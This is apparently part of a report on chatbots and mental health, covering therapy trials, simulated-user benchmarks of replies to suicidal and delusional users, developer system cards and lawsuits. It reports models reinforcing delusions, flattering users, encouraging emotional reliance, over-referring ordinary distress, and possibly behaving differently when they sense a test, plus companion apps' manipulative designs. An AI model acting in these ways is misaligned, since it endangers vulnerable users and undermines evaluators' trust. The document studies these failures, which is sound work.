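The strongest evidence that chatbots can help comes from products made to treat people. In the best-known trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The benefit was large by the standards of psychological treatment, and anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms improved too.

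Comparing a treatment with a waiting list makes the treatment look good, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot, or with a person who listened for the same length of time, would show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's therapeutic design. Still, a gap of 3.5 points would matter to many patients, and it would be inconsistent to take trials seriously only when they find harm.

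*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a newer trial that supports the same conclusion. Over six weeks, college students who received a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not.

These results may not carry over to ChatGPT or Replika. The Dartmouth team spent years building Therabot around established therapy techniques and trained it on expert-written conversations. The team excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and staff monitored the conversations so they could step in. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that reviews of therapeutic chatbots mostly cover specialised tools with safeguards and clinical oversight, whereas most reports of serious harm involve people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

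The British trial suggests that these differences matter. A month of emotional conversations with a general-purpose model had no detectable benefit for people's mental health beyond that of a single session. But the participants came from the general population and had less room to improve than Therabot's patients. A trial that gave similar patients either Therabot or an ordinary chatbot would settle the question. To be ethical, though, it would have to give the ordinary chatbot the same human supervision as Therabot, which would remove one of the differences that regulators most need to understand.

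### Why trials can say little about suicide or psychosis

Loneliness is easy to study because everyone has some level of it, so each participant contributes information, whereas almost no one in a trial of a rare event will experience the event.

Suppose that a serious psychiatric crisis happens to 1 in 10,000 people during a trial, and that a chatbot doubles this to 2 in 10,000. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists (the trial's power) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

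n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.0002, and the figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. The experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group, or 470,000 in total. Researchers would then expect about 24 crises in one group and 47 in the other, just enough to distinguish a doubling of the rate from chance.

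The trial by Kirk and colleagues, one of the largest so far, had 2,028 people. If they were split into two equal groups, and the chatbot doubled a crisis rate of 1 in 10,000 over the trial, we would expect about 0.1 crises in one group and 0.2 in the other. The most likely result is therefore no crises, whether or not the chatbot is dangerous. If 1 in 10,000 were instead the yearly rate, a four-week trial would need about 3 million people in each group to detect the doubling. Screening makes the problem worse, because researchers rightly turn away the people most likely to have a crisis.

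Trials can instead measure common outcomes, such as lost sleep, time away from friends or confidence in a mistaken belief, that might lead to rare ones. Measuring them is useful only if other evidence connects them to suicide or psychosis.

AI companies, unlike universities, have enough users for the larger trial. Assigning 470,000 people would involve less than 0.05 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and OpenAI already tests new versions on some of them. It could not ethically assign people to a chatbot it believed to be more dangerous, but it could give half the participants a promising safeguard and compare how the two groups fared. Measuring the outcomes would be harder, because a company can see that someone has stopped using their account but not whether they have lost interest, are in hospital or have died. It would need participants' consent to link their accounts to health and death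 records.

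## Tests of chatbots with scripted and simulated users

To test how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis without endangering anyone, researchers can use a simulated user, which is a script or a second AI model that plays a person in distress, and score the chatbot's replies. These tests measure only the chatbot's replies and can't show that a reply hurt anyone. But unlike with hospital records or lawsuits, researchers can send the same messages to a dozen chatbots and send them again when a new model comes out.

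### How a test works

VERA-MH, an open-source test for suicide risk led by staff at the mental health company Spring Health, is a good example of the procedure. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented people, or personas, who differ in age, isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose them. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 are at no risk. A language model plays each persona in a conversation of up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test.

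Another model then judges the transcript by answering up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, replied supportively and stayed within the proper limits of an AI. In each of the five areas, the most serious questions come first, and the first failure determines the rating for that area. Kind replies therefore can't offset a dangerous one, as they could if the test averaged scores across replies.

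Other tests use a fixed script, which makes chatbots easy to compare but means that the "user" sends the same messages whatever the chatbot writes. Researchers can also replay part of an existing conversation and have the chatbot write only the next reply.

### Single questions

The simplest tests send a chatbot one message in a new conversation. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a study in which 13 clinicians rated 30 questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and checked whether the replies answered it directly. Repetition matters because a chatbot's wording is partly random, so a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten will usually pass a test that asks only once.

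In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT replies to psychotic statements. They compared its replies to 79 statements that someone with psychosis might plausibly make with its replies to 79 ordinary ones, according to The Washington Times (2026). All three versions they tested often gave inappropriate or only partially appropriate replies to the psychotic statements. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. The researchers considered every version's rate of such replies unacceptable for a clinical or public health setting, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*.

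The best-known number from this study is in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The comparison is presumably with ordinary statements, which should almost never draw a bad reply. If so, even a modest failure rate would produce a large multiple, and readers can learn little from the figure about how often the replies were bad.

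Chatbots have improved most at handling messages that state the danger openly. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) acknowledged that leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content. It still rated their use for teenagers' mental health support an "unacceptable" risk, because they could not safely handle the full range of conditions. Many people in danger never say so explicitly, and a single-message test can't include hints that build up over time.

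### Conversations that escalate

Au Yeung and colleagues introduced psychosis-bench, an early test of this kind, in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). The test has 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion grows and leads towards something dangerous. Some users state their beliefs and plans openly, while others only imply them. The researchers scored eight models on whether they confirmed the delusion, helped with the harmful plan and offered safety advice.

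The models reinforced implicit delusions more than explicit ones. All of them did badly when a user described founding a cult as setting up a commune or retreat. In a more successful conversation, a chatbot refused the role of soulmate, recognized a veiled reference to self-harm and directed the user to emergency help with growing urgency. Those models are now old, but their weakness with implicit delusions matters because implicit warning signs are easy to miss in real conversations too.

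In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The messages came from a fictional user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually became psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated each reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the messages as signs of a mental health problem on day 3, and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Sonnet 4's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so on day 6, so one company's models can change a lot in a single generation.

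The chatbots did not always act usefully when they recognised a problem. GPT-5.1 Instant began using clinical language on day 7 but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, and kept offering itself as a source of support. Haiku 4.5 recommended stepping away on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues criticise GPT-5.1 Instant for acting as though its own help were enough, and Haiku 4.5 for treating ordinary distress as illness too soon. The criticism of Haiku 4.5 matters because a chatbot can get a high safety score by sending everyone away, including people who would then talk to nobody.

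*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how the earlier conversation affects a model's replies. For 116 turns, a researcher talked to GPT-5 as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Five models then answered the same test messages, on subjects such as stopping medication or hiding beliefs from a psychiatrist, after seeing none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all of it. The team presented GPT-5's side of the transcript to each model as its own earlier replies. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and protective behaviour without knowing which model had written them.

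| Model, tested in December 2025 | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full transcript, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew. A chatbot has to continue the text it is given, but it can evidently treat delusional text as a sign that the user is unwell. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, and the gap between the two groups is large enough to support that conclusion. But most scores rest on a single reply to each message, so small differences between models mean little.

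In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used messages from real users instead of an invented one. They took 589 stretches of conversation, involving 18 people, from the chat logs in the earlier study of delusional spirals, and had newer models write the next reply after each user message. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3 percent of the replies scored for it, compared with 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged suicide or violence in 63.2 percent of the relevant replies, up from 25 percent in the original conversations.

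The improvement was uneven. GPT-4o had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3 percent of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or otherwise acted like a companion about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving a model more time to reason before it answered made little difference.

With longer histories, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often. Failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. This seems to contradict the result for GPT-5.2 Instant, possibly because the two studies used different baselines. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, so the history supplied the first evidence that Lee was ill. The models in *DelusionEval* usually had some of the conversation already, and hundreds of extra messages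 may have added more pressure to go along with the user than new evidence of illness. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation needs testing.

### Suicide risk and emotional reliance

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest current test of chatbot replies to people at risk. The test ran 33 models in 125 configurations through conversations with the same 200 simulated patients, 160 of whom faced suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or several of these. The configurations scored from 52 to 96 out of 100 for handling risk. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for risk overall, and GPT-5.2 scored highest for suicide alone.

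Almost every model did well on clinical judgement, with an average score of 99.8. The models averaged only 79.9 on exploring risk, which means asking the follow-up questions a clinician would need answered, and the lowest score was 22.1. A model can therefore sound caring without finding out how much danger the person is in. Instructions to behave like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models.

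Emotional dependence is harder to test because a simulated user can't become attached, so a test can check only whether a chatbot encourages attachment. *DelusionEval* found relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, in 7.1 percent of the relevant replies from GPT-5.4-mini and 53.4 percent of those from a version of Grok 4.20. These scores come from judging one reply at a time, which can miss when a chatbot repeatedly supports someone's withdrawal from other people.

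Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across whole conversations instead. In their donated transcripts, open-source models detected 12 of 14 signs of overreliance satisfactorily in at least one configuration, but some signs came from so few users that the result may not hold for other users. Such models could help a company find dependent users in real conversations, which would be more informative than asking a model to imitate a dependent user.

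### Testing the app around the model

Most of these tests examine general-purpose models, but companion apps add features designed to bring people back. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, then left each app unused for periods of 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two people independently annotated most of the recordings for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests.

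All five apps had many of them. The annotators found 87 cases in which an app misled users, or hid or delayed information they needed. HiWaifu suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. Replika's "diary" helped give the impression that the character kept living while the app was closed.

The audit did not test replies to people in distress, since the researcher sent only a few exploratory messages. It did cover the app's menus and notifications, which a test of the model alone would miss. A company could put a model with an excellent safety score in an app that repeatedly prompts people to return, and still foster dependence. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of replies to goodbyes, by contrast, tested only what the companions wrote.

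### What the developers report

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The largest published gains came in late 2025. In October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 92 percent of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model's score for avoiding emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect.

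These numbers exaggerate how bad the older model was in ordinary use. OpenAI builds such tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, so an older model is almost bound to score low. Outside experts who compared 677 replies found 39 percent fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than the drop of almost 90 percent in the share of failures on the automated test. The two comparisons used different older models, so the percentages can't be compared exactly.

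OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on all tests using conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. Psychosis-bench had exposed models' weakness in such conversations a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI warns that the difficult cases can't be used to estimate how often failures happen in normal use.

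Anthropic's results improved sharply and then levelled off. *Protecting well-being of users*, published by Anthropic in December 2025, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of extended scenarios about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt in its own app. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well on user wellbeing as Opus 4.8, and that Mythos 5.1, a later model, had mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

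Fable 5 could lead *K-Bench* on risk despite these setbacks, because Anthropic was comparing it with its own earlier models on different tests. The repair is more troubling for companion apps, because changing the system prompt in Anthropic's app doesn't protect people who use the same model through another company's product unless that company writes similar instructions.

The outside tests are less encouraging for Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro never recognised the psychosis in Sterna and colleagues' script, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it only on day 26. Gemini 3 Pro was in the riskier group in Nicholls and colleagues' study. Google has since released newer models, so these results describe its earlier ones.

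### From one reply to a whole conversation

A chatbot that rarely gives an unsafe reply can still be likely to give at least one in a long conversation. Suppose each reply is safe 99 percent of the time, and one unsafe reply makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 200 replies in a conversation are safe is then 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 87 percent. If each reply were safe 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would still be about 18 percent.

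In real conversations, each reply shapes the next, so failures are not independent. Mehta and colleagues' chat logs suggest this for delusional statements. Good replies can persist too. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, a chatbot that had offered safety advice kept offering it if the delusion persisted or grew.

Suppose instead that a chatbot fails in a fifth of its replies in 5 percent of its 200-reply conversations and never fails in the rest. Its overall failure rate is still 1 percent per reply, but only about 5 percent of its conversations contain a failure, rather than 87 percent. Each of those conversations contains about 40 failures. This second chatbot may well be more dangerous, since someone can dismiss one odd reply more easily than weeks of agreement. The average safety score per reply is the same for both chatbots, so a test should also report how many conversations go wrong and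 how badly.

### How far to trust the scores

Simulated users are often unconvincing as patients. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues instructed them to write more like real users and to leave when the conversation stopped being useful, and many then quit in apparent frustration. An earlier validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), had three models play the same ten personas, which at least keeps the results from depending on one model's habits.

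Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients' messages with those of real people in 50 conversations and found the language similar. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the researchers could make the comparison only for simulated patients with no risk, and they have not shown that simulated suicidal patients write like real ones.

Replaying real conversations, as *DelusionEval* does, avoids this problem, but the user's next message always responds to the old chatbot's reply, not the new one. The test therefore can't show whether a good reply would have calmed the person down or sent them to a more agreeable chatbot. The transcripts also come from only 18 people.

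Graders agree well on some questions and poorly on others. In *K-Bench*, pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4 percent of the time, but only 65.7 percent when rating how severe a suicide risk was. An AI judge matched the clinicians' consensus in 94.2 percent of comparisons. A consensus is easier to match than one clinician's answers because it smooths out individual disagreements, so the higher figure doesn't show that the AI judge is better than the clinicians. Graders also agree easily on questions that nearly every chatbot passes.

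VERA-MH measures agreement between raters on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the AI judge agreed with them at least as well. The AI judge in *DelusionEval* agreed less closely with human raters, scoring 0.566 on a similar measure and matching them 77.9 percent of the time. Sterna and colleagues' four raters initially agreed so poorly on whether a chatbot had told the user to step away that the team had to write a stricter definition and code those replies again. Small differences between models in these tests may reflect the grading more than the chatbots' behavior.

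Models may also behave differently when something in the conversation suggests a test. To protect people's privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced the names in their transcripts with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat. They acknowledge that this could have revealed the test to the models. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't report it as a finding about its mental health tests. Developers can also train models on a test once it is public. Vowels and colleagues therefore keep their scenarios secret, which makes their work harder to check, while Belli and colleagues publish theirs.

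A model may behave differently in a test than in the product people use. Most researchers reach models through an interface for software developers, which leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, memory and warnings. Researchers almost never test the apps themselves, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the app and the developer interface directly in 56 conversations. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on their transcripts, it showed delusional behaviour less often than the original chatbots had (50.3 percent against 86.2 percent). Some drop was inevitable because they had deliberately chosen conversations that went badly, but missing memories and instructions may explain part of it. An app's safeguards could also make it safer than the model alone.

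None of these tests followed real users to see whether chatbots with better scores caused fewer injuries. Bergson and colleagues mention GPT-4o's poor results in simulations alongside their hospital cases, but their study can't show whether the two are linked. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because it shows that a chatbot will write something dangerous under at least some conditions. Moore and colleagues warn against treating a good result on their test as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

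If a chatbot gives no dangerous replies in 200 simulated conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent of conversations, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that roughly 1.2 million people a week had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each person had one such conversation a week, a failure rate of 1.5 percent would mean 18,000 conversations with a dangerous reply every week.

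## What courts and attorneys general have established

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on December 1, still treats it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Most rulings by American judges have allowed certain cases to go ahead or decided which courts should hear them. Character.AI and Google settled the best-known case without admitting liability. Nine states have sued OpenAI.

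### The ruling in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let every claim but one go forward. At that stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiff could win if her allegations were true.

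| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence through breaking a law on sexual content and minors | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats broke that law |
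| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Access to the app may not have been fair payment for his personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Florida law typically requires physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia |

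The deception claim comes closest to the EU's transparency duty. If Sewell believed that his chatbot character was a person, clear, repeated notices that it was an AI might have helped him more than they would have helped Ms. A, who understood how language models work.

Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged more than the sale of a routine service, which would not have been enough. According to Garcia, the underlying model began at Google, Google supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs, and Google's own researchers had documented the dangers.

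### When a chatbot counts as a product

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts developed the rule for physical objects such as cars and water heaters, and have generally refused to apply it to ideas or words. In one case that Conway cites, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

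Character.AI's maker argued that it offered a service. Garcia replied that an app can be partly a service and partly a product. Conway largely agreed with her. She relied partly on a Florida ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit claiming the app had distracted a driver. She decided that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included missing age checks, characters with human mannerisms, and no way for users to exclude indecent content.

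Some features are easy to classify under this test. An age check is part of the design, and a single remark about suicide is content. Sycophancy is much harder to classify. OpenAI's April 2025 update involved a new reward signal, which is clearly a design decision, but users experienced the result only through the chatbot's words. Conway's reasoning favours plaintiffs here, because she accepted that design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

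A company could object that any complaint about words could then be reframed as a complaint about the system that produced them, which would eliminate the exception for ideas. I think this objection is serious but weaker for a chatbot than for a novel, because a chatbot's developer can measure how often the product flatters people and retrain it without suppressing any particular idea.

### Whether its output is protected speech

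The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, barred the whole case. According to Futurism, they said it protected even "speech allegedly resulting in suicide." Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia answered that a chatbot's predicted text is not speech, and that the Constitution would not protect output this harmful even if it were speech.

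Conway accepted part of the companies' argument. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users may have a right to receive what it writes, and the company can defend that right for them. She compared this with a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

The companies still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway thought they had relied too heavily on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" communicate anyone's ideas. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI model. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't speech.

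Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

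The critics can reasonably argue that a chatbot's replies carry out human choices to some extent, because developers write rules for their models, choose examples of good answers and reward some responses over others. But few of those choices are about any particular message, and nobody at Character.AI decided what to tell Sewell Setzer. Even if the critics won this argument, some cases could continue, because the First Amendment leaves people liable for some speech, such as defamation.

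### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

On January 7, 2026, before the case reached trial, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

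The settlements don't show whether Character.AI contributed to any of the deaths. A company might settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would be expensive, or because it does not want a jury to read its internal emails. The settlements also left Conway's order as one trial judge's view, which other courts are free to reject.

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that when it filed, it had more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney.

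In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company was expensive to run and short of cash, so it might have failed even without the lawsuits.

Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". In their notice, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they accused the company of marketing the app as harmless entertainment while knowing it was dangerous. The states reserved the right to object later, but the notice was not a lawsuit or a formal objection. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had moved to block a sale of users' chats.

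In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but their chat logs may also be evidence, so somebody needs to preserve them for any future claims.

Bankruptcy also matters to families because people with claims against an insolvent company often recover only part of what they are owed, which gives them a strong reason to sue a richer partner as well. Garcia sued Google, and Suzanne Adams's estate sued Microsoft alongside OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

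### The cases against OpenAI and Google

Most of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved a request to coordinate 12 of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). One judge manages coordinated cases, but each keeps its own plaintiff and facts. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them, and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

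Eight of the cases appear in the motion for coordination. Five involve deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Four suits accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. Plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because a company can carelessly train a model to agree with people without wanting any of them to die.

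The motion alleges that several design features cause psychological dependence: a memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Experiments support some of these claims better than others. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, an engaging voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer than text did, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more certain they were right. But memory made little difference to most outcomes in the British trial. Constant availability is hard to call a defect, because it also makes a chatbot useful to someone who cannot sleep.

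Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, worked with other firms to file four more cases on October 14, 2026, including the Habib family's. It expects all four to join the coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes a proposed class action, filed on October 13, over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

The killing of Suzanne Adams led to two separate cases. Her estate's suit is part of the California proceeding, while the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case, arguing that it largely overlapped with hers. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, writing that whether ChatGPT's replies caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether they caused her son's suicide,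 as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Seeborg ruled on whether two courts could work in parallel, not on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is speech, or whether it caused either death. He was right to separate the question of what caused one death from what caused the other. ChatGPT could have helped direct Soelberg's delusions at his mother without being responsible for his decision to kill himself, and a jury would need different evidence for each.

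Other suits extend the same legal theories to different harms. Seven families of victims of a mass shooting at a Canadian school sued OpenAI in federal court in April, alleging that it chose not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her anti-seizure medicine before she died (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Her case may be easier to prove than the suicide cases, because if the chat log contains the schedule and she followed it, doctors can say what stopping the drug that way would do.

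Google also faces suits over its own chatbot, Gemini, including those by Jonathan Gavalas's family and the North Carolina couple. In these suits, Google can't argue, as it could in *Garcia*, that another company made the app.

### The states' consumer-protection suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state courts. These eight states used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so the attorneys general's shared conclusion does not represent eight independent investigations.

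A family suing over a suicide has to connect the chatbot to that death. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. If they win on that ground, a court will have found that OpenAI misled consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused anyone to die.

The states claim that OpenAI created a misleading appearance of safety, partly through public commitments such as its nonprofit origins, the minimum ages it gave for the app, and a promise of more computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. The suits also cover issues unrelated to mental health, including poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

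This theory makes some of the evidence more useful than it would be in a suicide case. A company's internal tests can show what it knew when it called a product safe, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to the product. OpenAI has admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. But no product used by a billion people is completely safe, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI promised and whether a reasonable parent would have thought the promise covered these risks.

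OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". It pointed to parental permission for under-18s, reminders to take breaks, and safeguards against self-harm content (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

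Those figures are good evidence that most teenagers are not in love with ChatGPT. They don't settle the states' case, because the alleged victims are unusual users. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for five hours, the average would still be under 13 minutes.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram in a settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. A similar agreement with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT treats children without a verdict or a finding of how many it had hurt.

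### Section 230 immunity

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the author but not Facebook. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not mention Section 230, so it offers no guidance on whether the immunity covers chatbots.

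Section 230 does not protect companies from claims over content they helped create, and a company arguably helps create its chatbot's replies because its model generates them. The company could answer that the model recombines other people's text in response to what the user typed. Character.AI could have added that users created many of its characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

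I think the argument against immunity is much stronger, at least for ChatGPT and Gemini. A user who types "I feel worthless" did not write the four-paragraph reply. Plaintiffs can also avoid part of the dispute by suing over age checks or warnings, which the company chooses regardless of who wrote the reply.

This defence is also in tension with the First Amendment one. A company that claims the output as its own protected expression has to stress how much its choices shape the replies, but to claim immunity it has to present them as somebody else's information. Lawyers may argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but evidence that helps one defence is likely to hurt the other. In *Garcia*, the companies partly avoided this problem by relying on users' right to receive speech.

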